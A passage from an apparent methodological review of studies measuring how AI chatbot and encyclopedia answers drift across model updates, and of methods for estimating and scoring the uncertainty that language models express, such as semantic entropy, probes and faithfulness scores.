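The step on 3 September appeared in several Claude and GPT models but not in Gemini. It would be odd for two competing companies to change several models on the same day, and the study used fixed, dated versions of Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to a footnote, the study switched to a different Perplexity model that day. If the researchers edited their software to do so, they may also have changed how it sent questions to the other models. This explanation, which the paper doesn't discuss, seems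 at least as likely as simultaneous unannounced updates.

The changes in content were mild. When asked before 3 September how men and women would vote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict and added that Kamala Harris was not currently the Democratic nominee. Afterwards, it still declined but added that nobody had confirmed Harris and Trump as the nominees. Cen and colleagues describe the two answers as semantically similar, but a flat denial had become a statement of doubt. Both answers were out of date, since Harris had become the nominee on 5 August. In late September, the model added to another refusal that voters with lower incomes may lean Democratic. This claim was new but did not contradict the earlier answer.

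The abrupt change in answers on 3 September was prominent for questions about predictions and exit polls but not for questions about the election process, the category closest to plain facts. This is only weak evidence that the facts were stable, because changing a date in an answer would barely change its embedding.

Answers also fluctuated from day to day without settling at a new level, most of all in Gemini 1.0 Pro. When asked for recent stories about Joe Biden, the model mentioned his approval ratings and his son's business dealings on one day, and classified documents, his age and inflation on another. Cen and colleagues say the source of this variation isn't well understood, because the temperature was set to zero. The batch-size effect that Thinking Machines later described is a likely explanation.

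The study has no repeated answers from the same day, so this fluctuation is its only noise floor. The paper describes the step changes as statistically significant, but the bands on its graphs show the spread among questions and, according to a footnote, aren't confidence intervals.

The results for models with search are harder to use. Every answer was capped at 128 tokens to save money, and some ended while still restating the question. That probably explains why Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search seemed unaffected by the step changes. A shift in GPT-4o with search around 11 October may have come from an increase in unfinished answers. The paper is also inconsistent about whether GPT-4o without search changed on 2 October.

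### Grok's scores for a pseudo-scientific claim

Most people use a chatbot through a website or an app, which the election study didn't test. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, tested both the websites and the APIs of Claude, Grok, GPT and Gemini. They asked each model to rate three statements for scientific credibility, from 0 to 100. The main statement followed the writer Frank Salter, who extends the biology of kinship to argue that ethnic groups have genetic interests that migration threatens. Mainstream evolutionary biologists reject this argument. The other two statements were controls. One stated a basic consensus about evolution, and the other stated a long-refuted theory of inheritance.

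The first round ran from 27 October to 3 November 2025 and the second from 8 to 11 November:

| Grok 4, main statement | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Website, mean score | 33.2 | 71.0 |
| Website, standard deviation | 30.6 | 2.0 |
| API, mean score | 24.8 | 24.8 |

In the first round, the website's scores ranged from 10 to 92. A tester who asked the question only once in each round could have recorded a large rise, no change or a fall. Repeating the question showed that the scores had gone from erratic to consistently high.

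On 7 November, Elon Musk reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompts, but xAI published no documentation. Scarso and colleagues don't know what changed. A new prompt or a different model behind the website would explain the result equally well. Later in November, Grok 4 Fast scored 70.0 in every run through the API, close to the website's 71.0, while Grok 4 averaged 24.2. The abstract says the behaviour changed overnight, but the rounds were five days apart, too far to establish that.

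By February 2026, the website had changed again. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 75.0 through the API but only 5.5 on the website, where it gave 0 in thirteen of fifteen runs and 40 and 42 in the other two. Gemini 3 Pro also differed, averaging 15.0 through its API and 35.7 on its website. An audit of an API is therefore poor evidence about the website of the same name.

Average scores can leave out refusals. In late November, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the main statement in all 15 runs on its website, but it gave a score of 25 every time through the API. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 API runs, and the study excluded those runs from the model's average. Neither model's successor refused. A drift audit should report refusals separately, as it should "I don't know" answers, because a system can start answering a question it used to decline without its average score changing.

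A credibility score of 71 is a judgment, so it isn't true or false in the way that a date is. The two control statements are closer to plain facts, and in all four rounds and on both interfaces, the models gave mean scores of 95 to 100 to the consensus and 0 to 5 to the refuted theory. Two statements are a very small sample, but the results suggest that an update can double the score of a contested claim while barely changing the scores for settled science.

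### A month of political judgments

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tracked answers from Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings, all through the ordinary chat interfaces. Twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, each rated the long-term effect on the United States of 40 presidential actions, on a scale from −5 to +5, and 15 hypothetical reforms, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each also stated its confidence from 1 to 5. These ratings, too, are judgments and have no answer key.

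The difference between the two runs of a day provides a noise floor. Scores for the same action differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average for Claude and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral. Between consecutive days, the difference was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger. The order of the items is the more likely cause of this increase, because it changed every day but was the same in both runs of a day. A day of news can hardly have caused it, because most of the actions were years old.

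The same-day figure is therefore too low to use as the noise baseline for comparisons across days. With the difference between consecutive days as the baseline, the increase over 25 days was only 0.06 to 0.14 points for every chatbot except Mistral. For most of the chatbots, any drift over that period had about the same effect as shuffling the list.

Vasilyev also identified three changes in the services:

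| Chatbot | When | Visible sign | Change in the judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | six days, 18–24 September | a later knowledge cutoff, if the user asked | mean reform score 3.67 → 3.41 |
| Mistral | from 27 September | redesigned options | confidence about actions 4.05 → 2.92 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | five days, 15–21 September | none | actions scored zero 2.5% → 14.3% |

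Sonnet 5 usually gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2026, but on those six days it gave August. Its scores for the presidential actions barely moved, although it gave zero somewhat more often. Its comments became about 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as slightly less beneficial. On 22 September, in the middle of the episode, it gave January again and its comments returned to their usual length. A model's statement about its own cutoff is unreliable, but here it changed at the same time as the comments, which suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

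Mistral's change was larger. Its scores for actions, ignoring plus and minus signs, fell from an average of 3.20 to 2.50, and its comments became about three times as long. The company had announced that it was moving accounts to a new interface but didn't say which model the interface used.

The judgments are the only evidence of the Opus episode, and Vasilyev saw the data before picking out the five unusual days. A fairer test compares all the days before 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, with all the days after. Eleven of twelve measures still differed between the two periods at the 5% level.

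Confidence fell in both the Mistral and Opus cases, although the evidence about the actions was essentially the same. A system's stated uncertainty can therefore drift too, and an audit that compares only the claims would miss this. Vasilyev also cites a 36-week study by Nogueira and colleagues (2026) that found a small rightward shift in the political answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, along with more hedging over time.

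### Two versions of Grokipedia

Batzdorfer and Tölkes (2026), in *Directional Semantic Drift Across Grokipedia Versions*, compared stored articles instead of chatbot answers. They matched the Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles on 1,387 cities, 986 in the United States and 401 in Germany. They saved both encyclopedias on 30 October 2025, when Grokipedia was at version 0.1, and again on 8 December, after the update to version 0.2.

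The method represents each article as the average of its sentence embeddings, then reduces that average to a point with ten coordinates. Points from different dates aren't directly comparable, so software rotates and resizes one set to fit the other, a step called Procrustes alignment. Drift is the distance between a city's two points after alignment.

In an analysis of 695 cities, Grokipedia's articles moved by 0.153 on average by this measure, and Wikipedia's by 0.152. Wikipedia serves as a comparison because people kept editing it as usual while xAI replaced Grokipedia's version. The two averages are nearly equal, so the measure doesn't isolate any drift specific to Grokipedia.

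There is also a problem with the alignment. Batzdorfer and Tölkes report a disparity of 0.99 between the two dates for each encyclopedia and 0.53 between the encyclopedias. They read this as minimal misalignment over time and substantial misalignment between the platforms. But SciPy, the software library they used, defines disparity as the sum of the squared differences that remain after alignment:

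disparity = Σ (reference point − aligned point)²

The library first scales each set so that its squared coordinates add up to 1. A perfect fit gives 0, and a higher number means a worse fit. The documentation for a similar function, MathWorks' *procrustes*, gives the range as 0 to 1. A disparity of 0.99 means the earlier and later positions had almost nothing in common, which is the opposite of the paper's interpretation. By a rough calculation, two unrelated sets of 695 random points in ten dimensions would also give about 0.99.

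Wikipedia's city articles are unlikely to have changed that much in 39 days. The software may have made a processing error, such as pairing the points of different cities. Or the paper may report a measure of similarity under the wrong name, in which case its interpretation would be correct. The movements make the second explanation less likely, because each encyclopedia seems to have moved almost three times as far from its own earlier version as the average distance between the two encyclopedias, 0.056.

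The reported direction of drift is also unreliable. The paper presents the mean angle for each comparison as evidence of systematic change, but in its robustness check the mean angle ranges from about −156° to 156° depending on the settings.

In version 0.1, 174 of the articles carried a notice that the text came from Wikipedia, and in version 0.2 none did. Articles that lost the notice ended up less similar to Wikipedia than those that never had one, which suggests that Grok had written new text for them. The study didn't compare claims, so it is unknown whether the new text changed any facts. It also didn't account for real changes in the facts, and a city can get a new mayor or population figure within six weeks.

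### Answers lost when a model is updated

Studies of model updates usually hold the facts fixed by giving both versions the same questions and answer key. Sheng and Lu found no single signal that best predicts, for every task and update, which right answers will turn wrong. They tested five updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice, maths and programming questions.

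They began with a simple statistical model that predicted losses from the new version's confidence in its answer. They then added other signals one at a time, such as the difference between the probabilities the two versions gave the same text, and checked whether each improved predictions on questions held back for testing. Confidence worked best for multiple choice and easier maths. Comparing probabilities helped more often with harder maths and programming. Combining several signals rarely predicted losses better than the best single signal.

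The evidence is thinnest for programming. One of the two tests had only 10 to 17 lost answers per update, too few to rank the signals with much certainty. Sheng and Lu took one answer per question at temperature zero, so they couldn't measure how much answers vary between runs of the same model. Cacioli's results suggest that some of the changes found this way are noise.

An auditor therefore can't rely on low confidence to identify the facts that an update has changed, and still needs a random sample of the old questions. Most of these signals also require access to a model's internal values, so outsiders can't calculate them for a closed model.

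Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, studied models that act as judges. The models graded how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared the grades with fixed human ones from 2019 and 2020. They tested 23 versions from six model families with two prompts. One asks for a grade directly, and the other has the model rate how well the passage answers a list of questions. The table gives the share of grades that exactly matched the human ones in the 2019 data:

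| Update | Direct prompt | Question list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini → GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% → 35.6% | 39.0% → 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3-8B | 58.1% → 42.8% | 47.9% → 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 → 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% → 54.1% | 52.1% → 52.7% |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 (8B) | 23.0% → 35.9% | 14.1% → 31.1% |

The update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini made the judge much worse with one prompt and better with the other. Updates that improved the judge's overall results also made some previously correct grades wrong. With the direct prompt, this happened at a rate of 5.7% for the Gemini update and 6.7% for the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. If the 6.7% is a share of all passages, Llama 3.1 misgraded more than a quarter of the passages that Llama 3 had graded correctly.

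To check for noise, Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times. The share of matching grades had a standard deviation below 0.1 percentage points. This shows that the totals were stable, but it doesn't measure how many grades would be lost through noise alone. The check also didn't cover the GPT models.

Relevance grades are also judgments, but the result matters for any audit that uses a language model to check claims. If the tester updates the judge between two audits, some verdicts will change even when the encyclopedia hasn't. As with a new extraction model, the remedy is to run the new judge on both versions of the encyclopedia.

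### How little of this is factual drift

| Study | What the systems answered | Facts held fixed? | Noise floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zaharia and Zou | prime numbers, among other tasks | yes, for the primes | yes |
| Cen and colleagues | election questions | for about a third of the questions | day-to-day variation only |
| Scarso and colleagues | credibility of three statements | yes, in effect | yes, repeated runs |
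| Vasilyev | effects of policies | mostly | yes, but too low across days |
| Batzdorfer and Tölkes | articles on cities | no | no, only a comparison with Wikipedia |
| Sheng and Lu | benchmark questions | yes | no |
| Yu and colleagues | relevance of passages | yes | for the totals of one model family |

Of the studies described earlier, Global-Liar and Cacioli's come closest to measuring factual drift. But Global-Liar didn't publish how many individual verdicts changed, and Cacioli tested small open models that few people use as a reference. None of the studies matched the claims of a deployed answer engine or encyclopedia across versions, then both ruled out changes in the facts and the evidence as causes and subtracted the noise.

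Random variation alone could be large. Vasilyev cites a 2024 audit in which Makhortykh and colleagues gave three chatbots prompts based on disinformation about the war in Ukraine. For up to 53% of the prompts, repeating the prompt in new chats produced answers that differed in accuracy.

Some of the missing work could be done with the answers that Cen and colleagues collected, all of which they have published. These include daily replies to 16 questions about the election process and weekly replies to 32 benchmark questions with answer keys. Anyone could extract the claims from those replies and calculate how often they changed, but small amounts of drift would be hard to separate from noise because the questions were not repeated on the same day.

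## Estimating the uncertainty that can be detected in a system's answers

Random variation between repeated answers makes drift harder to measure, but it is also the main evidence of uncertainty. Testers cannot directly observe what a model knows, so they estimate its uncertainty from its answers or, with enough access, from numbers it computes while writing. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) links confidence to consistency. A confident model would probably give the same answer if asked again, while an uncertain one would probably give a conflicting answer.

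### Whether the doubt lies in the model, the sources or the question

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang et al., 2026) describes the usual division of uncertainty into two kinds. One comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more training or a web search can reduce it. The other comes from the question itself, so neither helps. An answer engine may also retrieve pages that contradict each other.

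To measure how much of the disagreement comes from search, the tester pastes one set of saved pages at a time into the prompt, turns search off and repeats the question. If disagreement is the probability that two answers differ, then

part due to search = overall disagreement − average disagreement with the pages held fixed

The engine gave the medieval city's population as 50,000 fourteen times and 80,000 six times, so the overall disagreement is 0.42. Search accounts for all of this disagreement if each set of pages always leads to the same figure, and for none of it if the answers still split 14 to 6 with every set. In the second case, some of the disagreement may still come from pages within a set that contradict each other.

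Conflicts between sources don't always show up in a system's answers. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* found that misleading text in the prompt often led to confident wrong answers. An engine that always retrieves the same tourism site could date the Velisk Dam to 1964 every time, even though the water authority's page gives 1966. The tester has to read other sources to find the conflict.

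Some questions have several right answers. If two firms built a dam, a chatbot that names each firm half the time may not be uncertain about either. When experts disagree, as with the death toll of a plague, a model might instead repeat one popular estimate every time, so its answers would show no uncertainty about a figure that needs a qualification. It's best to mark both kinds of question in advance and report them separately.

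### What each method needs

| Method | What the tester needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among repeated answers | text of the answers | about ten answers |
| Disagreement across paraphrases | text of the answers | several answers to each wording |
| Semantic entropy | text, and token probabilities for one version | five to ten answers, plus grouping them |
| Token probabilities | log-probabilities from the provider | nothing beyond the answer |
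| Self-reported probability | text | one extra line or question |
| Activation probe | the model's internal values and labelled answers | little after training |

*SELFDOUBT* (2026) estimates that methods that sample repeatedly use 10 to 20 times as much computation as a single answer. The added computation is substantial for reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before each answer.

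### Repeating and rephrasing the question

The simplest estimate of a system's confidence in a claim is the share of repeated answers that agree with it. The tester asks the question in separate chats so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, and uses the system's normal temperature because temperature zero would hide most of the disagreement.

Ten identical answers are weaker evidence of stability than they look. If a model answers "1964" 90% of the time, there is still about a 35% chance that it will give that answer ten times in a row, and about a 59% chance that it will do so five times in a row.

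Asking a question repeatedly in the same words also misses doubt that depends on the wording. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers about Deir Huwayt and Qabu Shamsiyah changed from mostly right to mostly wrong when the tester swapped the two place names. Testers can detect this doubt by writing several paraphrases, asking each one several times and pooling the answers. Someone should check that the paraphrases mean the same thing, because "When did the dam open?" is a different question from "When did engineers complete the dam?"

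The tester should also shuffle the options in multiple-choice questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a study by Ding in which shuffling cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. Before the shuffle, some answers evidently agreed because of an option's position rather than its content.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how all of a system's answers are spread, whereas agreement with one claim ignores the spread of the other answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) brought the method to wide attention, building on a 2023 conference paper from the same group. The group designed it to detect confabulations, claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model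 sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

The tester samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates

entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. Suppose seven of ten answers give 1964, two give 1966 and one gives 1970. Then

entropy = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

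Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would have an entropy of 0 nats, and ten that all differ in meaning would have 2.30.

A model can state one fact in many ways, such as "1964", "In 1964" and "Engineers finished it in 1964", so answers are grouped by meaning before entropy is calculated. If all ten answers gave 1964 in different words, entropy calculated from the wording would be 2.30, the maximum, even though the answers agree completely.

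According to OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by the research group behind the paper, about five answers are enough, and the whole calculation takes roughly ten times as much computing as one answer. The original version weights each answer by its token probabilities. The version used in the dam example only counts answers, so it works with closed systems.

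Grouping can also go wrong. In one case OATML describes, the software put full dates and bare years into separate groups, so the model looked uncertain when it wasn't. If three of the seven answers for 1964 in the dam example said "March 1964" and were grouped separately, the entropy would rise from 0.80 to 1.28. The software also treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames.

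Entropy must be converted to a scale from 0 to 1 before it can be compared with decisiveness. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes a conversion that gives a confidence of 1 at zero entropy and falls smoothly towards 0 as entropy rises. Many curves do this, and they give different confidences for the same entropy. For the dam, *e* to the power of minus the entropy is 0.45, while 1 minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum is 0.65.

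Entropy also describes the whole question, whereas a user sees one claim. A user shown 1970 would see a claim that only one answer in ten supports, but the entropy is 0.80 whichever year is shown. The share of answers that agree with the claim shown is usually the better measure for scoring disclosure.

### Token probabilities and probes

If the model writes "1964" as two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 70%, the probability of the year is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. In a full sentence, each additional token lowers the product, so testers often average the log-probabilities instead. The average still mixes uncertainty about the year with uncertainty about the wording, so a stable fact can get a low score if the sentence is worded unusually.

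Most testers will have to work without token probabilities, but *SELFDOUBT* goes too far in describing them as unavailable from production APIs. Chauvin and colleagues got log-probabilities from 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter.

Log-probabilities also need testing on the exact system being assessed. In Althoubi's tests of a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, answers with a higher log-probability were more likely to be right when the model answered directly, but more likely to be wrong when it wrote out its reasoning first, even though the weights were the same.

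*I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) measures instability within a single answer by how strongly the token probabilities shift while the model reasons. An early shift can precede a correct answer, but an equally strong shift near the end more often precedes a wrong one, so the amount of instability alone is a poor measure of doubt.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The tester trains the probe on answers already marked right or wrong. The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes a related method, semantic entropy probes, which aim to detect the same uncertainty with less computation. *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports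 that tracking activations during generation worked better than both token probabilities and repeated sampling. Outsiders can use probes on open-weight models but not on closed ones.

### Asking the model for a probability

The tester can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. For longer texts, *SeSE* (2025) describes having the model give a number right after it extracts each claim, or rate the claims once the list is complete. In a variant called P(True), the tester shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true and reads off the probability of the token "True".

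A model generates a self-reported probability as text, just as it generates its answers, so the probability may also be wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that prompting alone doesn't reliably remove overconfidence, though combining stated confidence with repeated sampling can help.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested a combined score on three medium-sized open reasoning models. The score is the average of the share of answers that agreed with the majority and the mean confidence stated in those answers. If seven of ten answers gave 1964 with a mean stated confidence of 0.9, the score would be (0.7 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.8.

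The table shows the AUC, here the probability that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one:

| Signal | Maths | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, eight answers | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, eight answers | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both, two answers | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both, eight answers | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

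On average, combining agreement between answers with stated confidence worked better with two answers than either signal alone did with eight. In law, however, agreement among eight answers reached 0.668, compared with 0.654 for both signals with two answers and 0.594 for stated confidence alone. Most of the questions were multiple choice, so the results may not carry over to dates and names that a model has to supply itself.

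Stated confidence did much worse in a test closer to ordinary factual recall. Ou and colleagues gave trivia questions to a small Qwen3 model that answered without writing out its reasoning. Its stated probabilities had an AUC of 0.577, while semantic entropy reached 0.699 and averaged token probabilities 0.710. Counting the groups of answers did as well as semantic entropy, at 0.701. Self-assessment worked better in the larger of the two Qwen and Llama models they compared, which may partly explain the gap with Del and colleagues' results.

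Uncertainty is even harder to detect for individual claims in long answers. Liu and Wang found AUCs of 0.541, 0.591 and 0.691 on three tests when an untrained model gave a probability for each claim. Their training raised the first two to about 0.67 and slightly lowered the third.

An audit of disclosure should exclude stated probabilities from its estimate of detectable uncertainty, even if they improve the AUC. The audit compares the uncertainty disclosed in a system's answers with separate evidence, and stated probabilities are part of that disclosure.

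### How much a good score can tell the tester

Yona and colleagues reviewed published results and found that most AUCs for factual questions fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a model with well-calibrated confidence, an error rate of 25% and an AUC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them.

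Detectable uncertainty is a poor way to identify individual false claims. It is more useful for measuring disclosure, because a system can warn readers that it often gives conflicting answers even when it cannot determine which of them is right.

### Errors that repeat

In a statement published by the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar acknowledged that semantic entropy doesn't catch self-consistent errors, the wrong answers that a system gives every time.

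Tan and colleagues measured how much harder such errors are to detect. The table gives the range of AUCs across four open models and two sets of questions:

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Activation probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe with a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

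The poor result for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from the definition of a repeated error. If all the sampled answers have the same meaning, the entropy is zero, and no right answer can score lower. The results for the other methods are more informative because they show that repeated errors are also harder to find in token probabilities and activations. The probes did even worse when the training and test questions came from different sets, with AUCs of 0.69 to 0.79 on repeated errors.

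No general figure exists for how often such errors occur in current systems. The most direct result for a commercial model comes from Ding's study. According to Althoubi, when more than 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, it was wrong 48% of the time on a set of hard science questions. The figure is rough because students on a graduate course collected the answers and didn't record the exact model versions. On easier questions, high agreement would be much better evidence that an answer is right.

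Althoubi also tested whether reasoning makes errors more alike, using Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning from the same weights. Each model answered every question eight times. For a question with *n* wrong answers, of which *n*ₐ give the particular answer *a*, the probability that two wrong answers match is

Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1)

If six of the eight answers gave the wrong year for the dam's opening, and five of those six gave the same wrong year, the probability that two different wrong answers picked at random agree would be (5 × 4) / (6 × 5) = 0.67.

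Reasoning raised the probability that two wrong answers to the same question would match in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five tests. For the larger model on a test with ten options per question, the probability rose from 59% to 77%. If the model chose randomly among the nine wrong options, it would be 11%. The effect persisted when Althoubi compared only questions that the model often got wrong both with and without reasoning.

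Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The average share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%, but repeating the question was less likely to expose the errors that remained. All five tests used maths or multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear whether the same happens when a model recalls a date for an encyclopedia.

A second model can help because different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. Tan and colleagues got their best results by feeding one model's answers into another and combining probes on both. An outside tester can't run a probe on a closed system but can ask a different model the same question. If the two models disagree on a question with only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong.

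### Whether disagreement between versions is a sign of doubt

By the same reasoning, an earlier version of the system could serve as the second model. Suppose Qwen2.5 always named the blue whale as the loudest animal and Qwen3 always named the howler monkey. Each version would look certain on its own, but their disagreement would show that the answer needs checking.

None of these studies tested whether disagreement between versions predicts errors. It may predict them less well than disagreement between unrelated models, since successive versions from one developer probably share much of their training data and therefore some of their mistakes. Versions could also disagree because the fact changed or because the later version corrected an error.

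Until someone tests disagreement between versions as a measure of detectable uncertainty, it is best used to choose which claims to check. Including it in the estimate would also count the same change twice, as both drift and poor disclosure.

### What can be estimated for a stored article

Because a stored article is a single sample, the tester can't measure agreement without generating new answers.

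If the model that wrote the article is still available, the tester can turn each claim into questions, ask the model each one repeatedly, and calculate the entropy of its answers. Farquhar and colleagues introduced this method for longer texts. *SeSE* explains that a claim's final score is the average over its questions. Each question has to be specific enough to have one correct answer, such as "When did engineers complete the Velisk Dam?" If the tester instead asked "Which dam did engineers complete in 1964?", the model could correctly name many dams, and the varied answers would be mistaken for uncertainty about the Velisk Dam.

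Repeated questioning can measure a system's uncertainty only if the tester uses the model that produced the answers, under similar conditions. For example, a Grokipedia article may come from an older Grok model that had search results in its prompt. Repeated questions to the current Grok API would then measure the uncertainty of a different system.

When a tester can't access the original model, other models can still help find doubtful claims. Tan and colleagues used only the activations of a second model to judge answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The AUC on repeated errors was about 0.81 with either of two small models and 0.87 with either of two large ones, compared with 0.825 using the original model's own activations. But the test used short answers to science questions. To apply this method to an encyclopedia, the tester would first need a set of its claims that somebody had already checked.

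An encyclopedia may also contain more than one sample of the same claim. For example, a dam's completion year could appear in the articles on the dam, the river and the engineer. If the model wrote those articles separately, conflicting years would suggest uncertainty in the model or its sources. Matching years would be weaker evidence of certainty, because the year in one article could have been copied from another.

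Auditors can use judgments from other models and conflicts between articles to identify claims that deserve a warning, but neither measures the original model's confidence in a claim. If that model is unavailable, the audit should record its detectable uncertainty as "cannot be estimated" and report the outside evidence separately.

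## Comparing the uncertainty a system states with the uncertainty that can be detected

To score disclosure, a tester needs two numbers for each claim. One is the system's detectable confidence, for example 0.7 if seven of ten repeated answers agree with the claim. The other is the claim's decisiveness, which depends only on how the system worded the claim.

### Scoring how certain a claim sounds

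*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) defines decisiveness as the probability a reader would assign to a claim being true after seeing only the answer. "Engineers completed the Velisk Dam in 1964" would score close to 1, while "I think it was 1964, but I'm not sure" might score 0.4. Some earlier work recorded only whether a claim was hedged, so "almost certainly" counted the same as "conceivably". If the system states a number, such as "90% sure", the tester can use it directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) also mentions this option.

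Readers disagree about what hedging words mean. In 1951, a US intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". The analyst Sherman Kent later asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Even official definitions of "likely" differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for a probability of at least 66%, and US intelligence agencies for 55% to 80%. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia et al., 2025) sets it at 55% to 70%, based on a review of studies of how people interpret such words.

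Differences in how readers interpret hedges affect the score. If one reader takes "likely" to mean 0.6 and another takes it to mean 0.8, a "likely" claim with a detectable confidence of 0.9 is off by 0.3 for the first reader and 0.1 for the second. A tester should publish the value assigned to each hedge and recalculate the results with the lowest and highest plausible values.

Asking several people to rate every claim is slow, so researchers usually have a language model do it. They show this judge some hedged sentences with scores and ask it to score new ones. Yona and colleagues (2024) inserted hedges into 100 answers and found that their judge generally agreed with a survey of human readers. But when Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on 300 answers in *MetaFaith*, scores from the 2024 set-up had a correlation of only 0.21 with the human ratings. Their own best set-up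 reached 0.67. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) used a newer judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* and report a correlation of 0.88 for short answers.

A high correlation isn't enough, because a judge that rated every hedge 0.2 too high could still correlate perfectly with the readers' scores. The tester should also check the average difference between the judge's scores and the readers'.

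### The faithfulness score

Yona and colleagues compare the two numbers claim by claim:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − detectable confidence|

Here is the calculation for three claims about the dam, with an alternative in which the system hedges every claim to a decisiveness of 0.5:

| Claim | Confidence | Decisiveness | Gap | Gap if decisiveness is always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
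| Capacity of the reservoir | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Year of completion | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Cost of construction | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average gap | | | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Faithfulness | | | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The score penalizes a needless hedge as much as a missing one. But uniform hedging scores slightly better here, even though it doesn't let readers tell the reliable capacity figure from the doubtful cost figure.

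Studies also differ in how they count agreement. Suppose six of ten repeated answers give 1964, two give 1966 and two say "the 1960s". Yona and colleagues count every answer that doesn't contradict the claim "1964", which gives a confidence of 0.8. Liu and colleagues ask whether each answer supports the claim, which would probably give 0.6.

### Averaging over confidence levels

A plain average also favours systems that are usually sure of their answers. Suppose an encyclopedia has a confidence of 0.95 in nine claims and 0.2 in a tenth, and never hedges. Its faithfulness is 0.875, even though it didn't hedge the one claim that needed it.

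To correct for this, Yona and colleagues use a score called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten levels of confidence, calculate the average faithfulness within each level, and then average the ten results. The low-confidence levels therefore count as much as the high-confidence ones, even if they contain few answers. A system that never hedges has a faithfulness equal to its confidence at each level, so it scores about 0.05 at the lowest level, 0.95 at the highest and 0.5 overall.

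The conditional score doesn't solve the problem of uniform hedging, though. If a system's decisiveness is always 0.5, the gap is 0.45 at the lowest and highest levels and 0.05 at the two middle ones. The average gap is 0.25, so the system scores 0.75.

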